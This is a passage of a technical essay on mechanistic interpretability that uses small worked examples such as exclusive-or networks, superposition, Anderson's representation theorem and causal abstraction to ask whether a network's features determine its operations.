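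The same is true of raw activations, and this is the weakness in the arrangement that He and colleagues propose. A feature is an interpretation of activations, and an operation such as "and" is an interpretation of weights. Their arrangement puts features at the middle level and weights at the bottom, so it compares interpreted variables with uninterpreted operations. He and colleagues themselves quote the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas, who warn that "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". A more even arrangement would put activations and weights at the bottom, and features and the operations on them in the middle, where Marr had representation and algorithm.

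## Is every feature the output of a computation on earlier features?

The one-object view rests on the argument that every feature in a layered network is the output of a computation on earlier features. Most of that argument is correct, but it is not enough to establish the view.

### Features, weights and programs

*Zoom In* makes the one-object view attractive. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if we understand the features in two neighboring layers, we should also be able to understand the weights between them. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 fit this expectation, because their weights show how the network assembles a long curve from short pieces. Each detector gets its input mainly from cruder curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the positive weights in the grid lie along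 a curve of that orientation. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights there instead. For curve detectors at other angles, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

In the essay that compares networks with compiled programs, Olah gives a table of what corresponds to what:

| Computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
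| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | A layer's activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The table puts parameters and variables in separate rows, but Olah ties them closely together. In his example, y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, yet x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. Parameters likewise make sense only through the activations they connect. Olah suggests that if all the features were interpretable, one could split a network into single parameters and read each as a connection between two features.

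The strongest version of the one-object claim is that a complete list of features, each with its formula in terms of earlier features, fully describes the network. If so, studying the operations separately would reveal nothing more.

### Deriving the claim

Suppose a layer computes h' = ReLU(Wh + b) from the activations h of the layer before. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose what they learned earlier, writes a layer's activations as a sum of feature vectors:

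h = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₙφₙ

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that measures how strongly the feature is present in the current input. Substituting this sum into the layer's formula gives

h' = ReLU(f₁Wφ₁ + f₂Wφ₂ + … + fₙWφₙ + b)

Training has fixed W, b and the φ's, so only the f's vary from input to input. A feature in the new layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in h', so its value depends on the f's and nothing else. If the new feature g is a single unit with incoming weights w and bias c, its formula is

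g = ReLU(f₁(w·φ₁) + f₂(w·φ₂) + … + fₙ(w·φₙ) + c)

The number w·φ₁ is the effective weight from the first feature to g. Researchers also call it a virtual weight, because it need not appear anywhere in the network's files.

We can check this on the exclusive-or network. Its hidden layer (h1, h2) is OR × (1, 0) + AND × (1, 1), since h1 = OR + AND and h2 = AND. The output weights are 1 and −2, so the effective weight from OR is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 and the effective weight from AND is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. This gives y = OR − AND, which is exclusive-or.

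The same step works at every layer, so we can trace any feature back through earlier features to the input. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) formalize this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. In their model, each layer has a set of features, each feature is a function of some of the features in the previous set, and the whole sequence is the network's "feature circuit". Their basic example is "and", computed as ReLU(x + y − 1), the same formula as h2. In networks they trained on logic problems, they found a softer version, in which training determines the number to subtract.

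The derivation assumes that the listed features add up to h exactly. Lists from sparse autoencoders usually leave a remainder, and W acts on the remainder too, so later features depend partly on something that isn't on the list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* also notes that a sparse autoencoder gives only one of several possible decompositions of the activations. The derivation works for any list that adds up to h, but the formulas depend on which list is used.

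### One equation for each computed variable

Structural causal models, which scientists use to describe causes and effects, have the same form as the feature circuit. *Causal Models* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a gas grill:

gas level = gas connected × gas knob

flame = gas level × igniter

meat cooked = flame × meat on

Each equation has one effect on the left and its causes on the right. The gas level, the flame and the cooking of the meat each have an equation. The other four variables are exogenous, which means that their values are set outside the model. Given those values, the equations determine the rest. In the exclusive-or network, a and b are exogenous, and h1, h2 and y have one equation each. In both models, each non-exogenous variable has exactly one equation, which is as much support for the one-object view as one could expect from a formal framework.

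The same framework lets us separate a variable from its equation. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is on high and someone has pressed the igniter. The flame is then 3, and any meat on the grill comes out well done. To model someone forcing the flame to low, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare. The flame is still a variable, and the meat still depends on it in the same way, but a different equation sets the flame's value. We can do the same to the network by fixing h2 at 0 for every input. Then y equals h1, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows.

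Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables and a set of mechanisms, one per variable. They also allow one mechanism to be swapped for another, such as an "and" gate for a gate that tests whether two inputs are equal. A variable can keep its place in the model when its mechanism is swapped, so the two are not identical, even though each variable has exactly one mechanism.

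Research on the curve detectors relied on this difference. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units detect curves. Four use no weights and are based on images generated to excite a unit strongly, natural images that excite it strongly, drawings of curves, and photographs rotated step by step. Two others are based on the weights that build a curve detector and the later features that use it. For the last, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

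A causal model's diagram has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation, but it does not show the equation itself. In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 each have arrows from a and b and an arrow to y, so the diagram does not show which is the count and which is AND. Labeling the arrows with their weights would not help, because h1 and h2 differ only in their biases.

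### Inputs and copies

Input features are not computed from earlier features. In InceptionV1 they are the colors of the pixels, and in a language model they are the tokens and their positions. Geiger and colleagues give each input a mechanism for uniformity, but it is only a constant, which they override to present a different input. The one-object claim can therefore apply only to computed features.

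Features that the network carries forward unchanged are a less obvious difficulty. In a transformer, a layer with output F(x) turns the residual stream x into x + F(x). *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* describes the reading and the writing as linear steps at either end of the layer's own processing. If we read a feature from the stream with a vector r, its new value is

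r·(x + F(x)) = r·x + r·F(x)

When the layer adds nothing along r, the second term is zero and the feature stays as it was. It is more natural to call this the same feature, with one operation that produced it and many layers that could use it, than to call it the output of a copying operation. If we counted each copy as a new feature, much as static single assignment gives a program variable a new name whenever it changes, a feature that a network computes in layer 3 and leaves alone through layer 30 would count as 28 features, 27 of them copies.

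Several layers can also contribute to one feature in the residual stream. The feature's value at any depth is its starting value plus whatever each layer so far has added along r. If layers 3, 7 and 12 each add some evidence that a passage is in French, no single layer computes the feature "French". It still has a formula in terms of earlier features, but that formula spans many layers.

### Interference

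Superposition changes what the formulas contain. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, return to the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

They point out that such a network is also a very simple circuit, whose task is to copy each feature to its own output. The entries of WᵀW are the effective weights between features. If the network had a dimension for every feature, each output could depend on only one input.

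With five features in two dimensions, this is impossible. Suppose the five feature vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The effective weight from a feature is 1 to its own output, 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the totals for the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU set every output to 0 except feature 1's, which is 0.69. But when features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, each has a total of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the only nonzero output is for feature 2, which was inactive.

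Every output in this network is still a function of earlier features, as the derivation requires, but it depends on all five when the task needs only one. The parameters also cannot each connect just two features. W's ten entries together produce 25 effective weights, and changing one entry alters a feature's effective weights to all five outputs.

The Transformer Circuits Thread note on interference weights measured this in a trained one-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. The researchers extracted the model's features with a transcoder, a wider and sparser replacement for part of the layer, trained to imitate that part. They then wrote out every effective weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the model's next-token predictions favors "utions", although "utions" never follows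 "IN" in the training data. Other contributions usually outweigh this connection.

Removing the least influential 70% of the effective weights raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Most of the formula for a typical feature could therefore be removed with little increase in loss, but about 100 million effective weights would remain.

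### Operations that no single weight performs

Even without superposition, a single weight rarely amounts to an operation. In h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), the two weights, the bias and the ReLU together compute "and" when a and b are each 0 or 1. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises h2 to 1 if b is 1 but leaves it at 0 if b is 0, so a has no fixed effect on h2.

Multiplying weights across two layers can even make a connection appear to be missing. Let p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x) and s = p + q, so that s is the absolute value of x. The products of the weights along the two paths from x to s are 1 and −1, which add up to zero even though s depends on x. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in InceptionV1, whose boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. A unit two layers earlier that responds to fine texture can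 excite a boundary detector in one context and inhibit it in another. When the researchers multiplied the weights and ignored the nonlinearity between them, the two effects canceled.

A feature from the one-layer language model shows that reading weights one at a time can mislead. The feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks a token's position. Positions also reach the feature through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The researchers found that attention supplies the evidence that the text is code. Line breaks and other blank tokens get similar amounts of this evidence, but the direct weights from the other blank tokens are strongly negative, so those tokens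 would need much more of it to activate the feature. The important direct weights here therefore mostly prevent the feature from firing.

An operation can also be spread over several units. Adler and colleagues describe a network that computes "x3 and x6" on two units that can also help compute other features. Suppose one of them also receives x2, because it helps compute "x2 and x4". If x2 and x3 are 1 while x4 and x6 are 0, that unit becomes active although neither "and" is true. The other unit for "x3 and x6" stays at 0, which prevents a mistake. Adler and colleagues add that the choice of units is fairly independent of the function they compute. The shared units bring the right inputs together, and the network could then perform any of several functions on them.

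### Inclusive-or in the hidden layer

Inclusive-or is the clearest test of what the derivation proves, because it can be decoded as h1 − h2 but no single unit represents it. The output unit combines h1 and h2 with weights of 1 and −2, rather than the 1 and −1 that would give inclusive-or, and nothing after the hidden layer receives inclusive-or as an input.

Inclusive-or still has a formula, ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), as does every weighted sum of the hidden units, such as 0.3h1 + 7h2. The derivation applies equally to all directions, including mixtures such as the "car and cat detector" that Olah did not want to count as a feature. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. He also suggests defining them as whatever would have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. We cannot use the derivation to determine which directions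 satisfy either definition.

It may seem odd to call inclusive-or unused when the formula y = OR − AND gives it a weight of 1. The explanation is that a feature's effective weight depends on the other features in the list. Two variables are enough to describe this hidden layer, and we can pair inclusive-or with different partners:

| Variable listed with OR | Formula for the output | Weight on OR |
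|---|---|---|
| h2, which is AND | OR − h2 | 1 |
| h1, the count | 2 × OR − h1 | 2 |
| h1 − 2h2, which is exclusive-or | h1 − 2h2 | 0 |

All three formulas are correct on every input. An intervention does not settle the matter unless we also say what it holds fixed. On the input (0, 1), the hidden layer is (1, 0). Setting inclusive-or to 0 while holding h2 fixed changes the layer to (0, 0), and the output falls from 1 to 0. On the input (1, 1), the hidden layer is (2, 1). Setting inclusive-or to 0 while holding h1 − 2h2 fixed changes the layer to (0, 0), but the output stays at 0.

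Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case with two circuits that each take two pairs of inputs. Both compute whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. In the first circuit, B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second does, and the circuit compares the two to get its output. In the second, D1 also records whether the first pair matches, but D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. But D1 and D2 together determine B2, so a one-to-one change of variables turns the second circuit into the first, where the output depends on the quantity that D1 recorded, now called B1.

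For Geiger and colleagues, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Inclusive-or meets the information condition, but whether it meets the use condition depends on the choice of variables. They accept that even the circuit with D1 represents, in a sense, whether the first pair matches. To show that representation's effect on the output, though, they have to replace whole functions in the circuit as well as change D1's value.

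One reason to prefer h1 and h2 to the alternatives in the table is that the network applies its ReLU to each of them separately and never to inclusive-or. Olah argues that applying an activation function to each unit separately encourages features to line up with single units. Inclusive-or can be read from the hidden layer but is not one of its units, and researchers run experiments on trained networks to find larger examples of such variables. Checking what the ReLU is applied to is less helpful when a layer has more features than units, because superposition spreads features across many units.

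The one-object view also requires that the features determine the operations. The derivation cannot show this because it starts from the weights, W, and uses them in every formula. With the weights, the biases and a list of feature vectors, we can calculate how each later feature arises, but the feature values alone do not give us W. Two different formulas can fit the same column of values, as they did for h2.

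## How far can the variables change while the function stays the same?

A system's variables can change while its function from input to output stays the same, as long as its operations change to compensate. How far the variables can change depends on how much of the system an investigator can observe.

### Evidence from behavior alone

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people store in their minds when they imagine an object. Some thought it was something like a picture, and others a set of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioral experiments could not settle the matter. An experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

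The argument uses three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one internal representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. The response to a stimulus S is then D T E(S), read from right to left. Suppose that a function f translates every representation in this theory into a different format, and that its inverse f⁻¹ translates it back without loss. We can then build a rival theory in the new format:

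E* = f E

T* = f T f⁻¹

D* = D f⁻¹

The rival theory's response to S is D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S). Each f⁻¹ f cancels, leaving D T E(S), the original theory's response. The cancellation works for any number of transformations in a row, and every intermediate state in one theory is a translation of a state in the other. If the corresponding steps also take the same time, the two theories predict the same reaction times.

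Marr described the same freedom when he remarked that there is usually a wide choice of representation. A machine that stores numbers as Roman numerals could convert them to decimal, multiply by twelve and convert back, and nobody could tell from its answers which notation it used for storage.

Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In his picture theory, people store the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turn the grid by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. In his propositional theory, they store statements about the letter's lines, including their lengths, the angles between them and their orientation, and turn the letter by changing only the statements about orientation. This is much simpler than converting the statements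 to a grid, turning the grid and converting it back, which is what the formula for T* literally prescribes.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including assuming that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories, and inferring that propositional models deserve as much credence as image models because they can account for the same data. He held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that imagery is apparently such a case.

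Zenon Pylyshyn, who favored propositions, also published a critique in 1979. He and Anderson agreed that a theory must specify both a representation and a process, but Pylyshyn thought that evidence could still be used to choose between such pairs. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same output was "relative complexity evidence", which is evidence about how much harder one input is than another, such as the extra time people take with a letter that is tilted further.

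Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but he had already discussed timing in his original paper. He wrote there that assuming an orientation changes in small, slow steps is no more arbitrary than assuming a picture does. This seems right for the letters. A program could set the orientation to upright in one step, and it could also calculate where every dot in the grid belongs after a large turn and move them all at once, so both theories need an extra assumption to make the turning gradual.

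Anderson's reply is weaker when no simple T* exists. The rival then has to translate, run the original process and translate back in the time the original takes. He accepted that such a theory would be rejected as less parsimonious, and that knowledge of the brain might rule out the necessary speed. He also explicitly excepted cases with "decisive physiological data". Researchers who study neural networks have the equivalent of such data, since they can record every activation and read every weight.

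### The same cancellation in a linear network

Full access does not remove the freedom to choose other variables. A two-layer linear network has no nonlinearity, so its hidden layer is h = W1x and its output is y = W2W1x. Take any matrix Q that has an inverse, and replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹. The hidden layer becomes Qh, and the output is

W2Q⁻¹QW1x = W2W1x

This is Anderson's construction with W1 as the encoding, W2 as the decoding and Q as f.

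Suppose W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the two hidden units hold the sum and difference of the inputs. Let W2 have rows (2, 1) and (2, −1). The input (2, 1) gives hidden activations of 3 and 1, and outputs of 2·3 + 1 = 7 and 2·3 − 1 = 5.

Let Q have the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). Then QW1 has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hidden units hold the two inputs. Q⁻¹ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so W2Q⁻¹ has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The same input gives hidden activations of 2 and 1, and outputs of 3·2 + 1 = 7 and 2 + 3·1 = 5. If Q instead has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), the result is the last line of this table.

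| Hidden units p and q | Activations for (2, 1) | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 3, 1 | 2p + q = 7 | 2p − q = 5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2, 1 | 3p + q = 7 | p + 3q = 5 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 5, 3 | 2p − q = 7 | 5q − 2p = 5 |

Because Q has an inverse, a linear decoder can recover the same information, such as the sum of the inputs, from the hidden layers of all three networks. But the networks differ in how similar the hidden vectors for two inputs are. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce perpendicular hidden vectors in the first two networks. In the third, they produce (2, 1) and (1, 1), which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95.

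### Drawing an elephant in the hidden layer

Neuroscientists often compare brains and networks by such similarities. They record the activity for many inputs, measure how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs, and put the results in a similarity matrix. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked when this matrix depends on the task. They derived formulas for every set of weights that minimizes a two-layer linear network's training error, and distinguished four classes of solution. In this table, "size" means a sum of squares.

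| Class of solution | What it minimizes besides training error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W2W1 | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W2 | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W1 plus that of W2 | Yes |

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fix its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the particular weights. General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden layer. To show this, the researchers took a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, and chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but its highly structured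 similarity matrix reflects the elephant rather than the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden vectors. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

Trained networks seldom have arbitrary hidden representations, so something must favor orderly ones. Input noise does not, because adding noise n to the input changes the output by W2W1n, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. The effect is therefore the same however the function is split between W1 and W2. Error on new data also depends only on the overall map, so the hidden layer gives no information about it.

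Noise in W1 passes through W2, so large output weights amplify it. Noise in W2 multiplies the hidden activations, so large activations amplify it. The total output error therefore depends on how the network's function is split between the layers, and Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize it. Robustness to parameter noise, unlike robustness to input noise, thus requires a linear network to use task-specific representations.

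The two-by-two example shows the difference. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and equal noise affects every weight. Apart from a term that is the same for all the networks, the expected damage is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This total is 14 for the network that holds the sum and difference of the inputs, 22 for the one that holds the inputs themselves, and 41 for the third. The lowest possible total is 12, which a network reaches if one hidden unit holds √2 times the sum of the inputs and the other holds their difference.

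Parameter noise fixes the geometry of the hidden layer but not what each unit holds, because rotating the two hidden units together leaves the total at 12. Every network with that total gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) a cosine of one third in the hidden layer, but its units need not hold the sum or the difference.

This freedom affects how we should interpret experiments. Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among solutions that compute the same function. A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the networks' outputs had not changed. They also found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which classes of solution the networks belonged to, and less on whether they computed the same function. Two networks with matching variables may compute different functions, since they can differ in W2 alone.

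### What a ReLU allows

Inserting a ReLU between the layers rules out most of the changes of variables that leave a linear network's function the same. The output becomes W2·ReLU(W1x), and replacing W1 with QW1 puts Q inside the ReLU, so applying Q⁻¹ after the ReLU generally cannot cancel it.

For example, suppose we rotate two units by 90 degrees before a ReLU, turning (z1, z2) into (−z2, z1). Without the rotation, the ReLU leaves (1, 1) and (1, 2) unchanged, so later layers receive different inputs. With the rotation, the pairs become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 1), so no choice of output weights can recover the difference.

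Two kinds of change leave the function the same. We can reorder the units, as long as we reorder their outgoing weights to match. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) when k is positive. In the first exclusive-or network, h2 could become ReLU(3a + 3b − 3), with an output weight of −⅔ instead of −2. It would then be 3 instead of 1 when both inputs are 1, but it would still represent "and". A negative multiplier does not work, because it makes the ReLU's positive inputs negative, and the ReLU outputs zero for those.

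These limits apply to units with their own nonlinearity. Layers read from and write to a transformer's residual stream linearly, so the stream can still largely be rotated without changing the function.

Braun and colleagues list other changes that preserve a ReLU network's function exactly, such as adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then used such changes to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix. Next, they required only that the network give every training image the same label as before, and reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The picture shows how much freedom a wide layer has when only the labels must stay the same, not when the exact outputs must.

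When noise was added to the parameters, test error again rose faster in networks with rescaled, duplicated or unused units than in the original networks. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. This agrees with the linear result, but it comes from simulations of one task, and nobody has fully described the solutions of nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure toward robust weights, including from training methods that favor small weights, may help explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations.

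### A second exclusive-or network

Reordering and rescaling keep the same variables in a slightly different form. Networks with the same function can differ much more than that. Here is another way to compute exclusive-or:

g1 = ReLU(a − b)

g2 = ReLU(b − a)

y = g1 + g2

| a | b | g1 | g2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

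The first network counts the active inputs and subtracts twice their AND. This network detects "a without b" and "b without a" and adds the results. The operations also differ. This network needs both of its ReLUs, because without them a − b and b − a would always add up to zero, whereas the ReLU in the first network's h1 never changes anything.

Neither network's hidden layer can be calculated from the other's. The first network has the same hidden vector for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its hidden layer doesn't encode which input was the 1. The second network's hidden layer distinguishes those two cases but has the same vector for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it doesn't encode the number of 1s, as the first network's does.

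In the dispute about imagery, Anderson's theorem guarantees a mimic only if the new representation preserves every distinction that the old one makes. Neither exclusive-or network preserves all of the other's distinctions, so Hayes-Roth was right that we cannot assume an invertible function between rival accounts. But the two networks give the same answers on all four inputs, so the lack of such a function does not guarantee that we can tell rivals apart by their behavior. A new input might distinguish them. For example, when a and b are both 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

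An investigator who can see the hidden layers can immediately tell the networks apart. Identifying a large network's algorithm is harder because its variables rarely correspond to single units.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. An investigator proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, along with a map between those variables and the network's activations. The algorithm passes if changing one of its variables always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

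In the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs are alike, the proposed algorithm records whether the items in each pair match and then compares the two records. We run the network on an input where only the first pair matches, so the correct answer is no. We then run it on an input whose first pair does not match, copy the activations that supposedly record this, and insert them into the first run. According to the algorithm, the network should now answer yes, because both pairs are recorded as not matching. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it gives the algorithm's answer.

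Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for this task, and its first layer contains the units from the second exclusive-or network. For each pair of inputs, one unit computes ReLU(a − b) and another computes ReLU(b − a). The two activations are equal only when the inputs match, so together the units carry the algorithm's record of whether they match. Geiger and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which researchers could not find the algorithm in a trained network by assigning sets of units to its variables, but did find it after rotating the hidden layer.

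The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The investigator assigns some of these coordinates to each variable, makes the swap there, and uses φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

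- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently elaborate φ can identify the input from that vector and look up the value of each variable in the algorithm. After a swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return some vector from which the rest of the network produces the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

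Both exclusive-or networks violate the second assumption, because each gives two different inputs the same hidden vector. No map, however elaborate, can recover the value of *a* from the first network's hidden layer. Discarding information therefore limits which algorithms a network can match. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly discards nothing, and they cite evidence that trained models come close to this.

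### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn such maps in practice. They trained small networks, with three layers and 16 units per hidden layer, to determine whether two pairs are alike. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network stores the results of those checks in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stores those results. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

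One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network's activations seem to contain the necessary information. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from data.

Their other main task used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. A prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every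 size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these results go beyond it.

A model with random weights has not learned to track the order of names, so the learned map must supply most of the computation that the investigator attributes to the model. Results during training support this. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

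### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Causal abstraction shows almost nothing about a network if the map is unrestricted, but it may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly if the map must be linear. Geiger and colleagues mention one such nonlinear case, in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store which symbol appeared as a direction, and its position as the order of magnitude along that direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no comparable example in a large pretrained language model.

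In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement any computation. They see nothing wrong with an elaborate map if we only want to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, since the map does identify changes that have the desired effects. But we usually want an explanation that also lets us predict what the network will do with new inputs, so the map has to work on inputs that weren't used to find it.

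Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. The learned maps had low accuracy when the test prompts contained names that had not appeared during the maps' training. A map that had found the model's own way of recording the order of names should have worked for new names too. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

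Generalization is a better criterion than linearity because it does not assume how networks store information. It is also a matter of degree, since investigators have to decide which new inputs count. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps in the Pythia experiment but say they cannot justify this formally. They add that even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

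The usual argument for linear maps, which Geiger and colleagues also mention, is that they find what a later layer could extract. The same argument is used for simple readers. A unit in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a linearly decodable quantity directly, whereas a nonlinear encoding might take several more layers to decode. If this is the reason for restricting the map, deciding which variables a network represents requires some knowledge of the operations it can perform on them.

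## Does a list of features reveal the operations?

Researchers studying large language models usually start with the variables. They split each layer's activations into features, often with a sparse autoencoder, and then try to work out how the features in one layer produce those in the next. This works well only if the network's operations use these features.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

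In January 2025, researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the features on such lists are often the wrong ones. They were criticizing methods that explain one layer's activations in isolation, such as sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They expect these methods to find "features of the activations", which describe the patterns in the activations as briefly as possible. They distinguish these from "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. One way to define the model's features is to draw each feature as a node, with arrows to the later features it helps compute, and choose the features that make the whole graph simplest.

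One of Apollo's examples has four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Suppose a layer has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, so that a red square gives the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose also that the next layer has four units, each of which depends on just one of these properties. A sparse autoencoder with four directions could describe the first layer in either of two ways:

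| | List of properties | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Red, blue, square, circle | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Directions active for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Arrows to the next layer's four units | 4 | 8 |

Both lists reproduce every activation exactly. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to keep few directions active at once, so it will learn the list of objects. That list doubles the number of arrows, because the next layer's "red" unit depends on both "red square" and "red circle". Apollo's researchers add that sparse autoencoders do not always combine features this way, because keeping the features separate can be sparser when several of each kind are active at once. They argue that the sparsest list is not necessarily the one that suits the later layers.

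Another example is a layer of ten ReLU units that helps a network approximate x². In one version, which works for x between −5 and 5, five units compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 4), and the other five do the same with −x in place of x. The output adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) once each and the other eight units twice each. When x is 3, the active units hold 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 3 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 9. The output is exact when x is a whole number and never off by more than 0.25 in this range.

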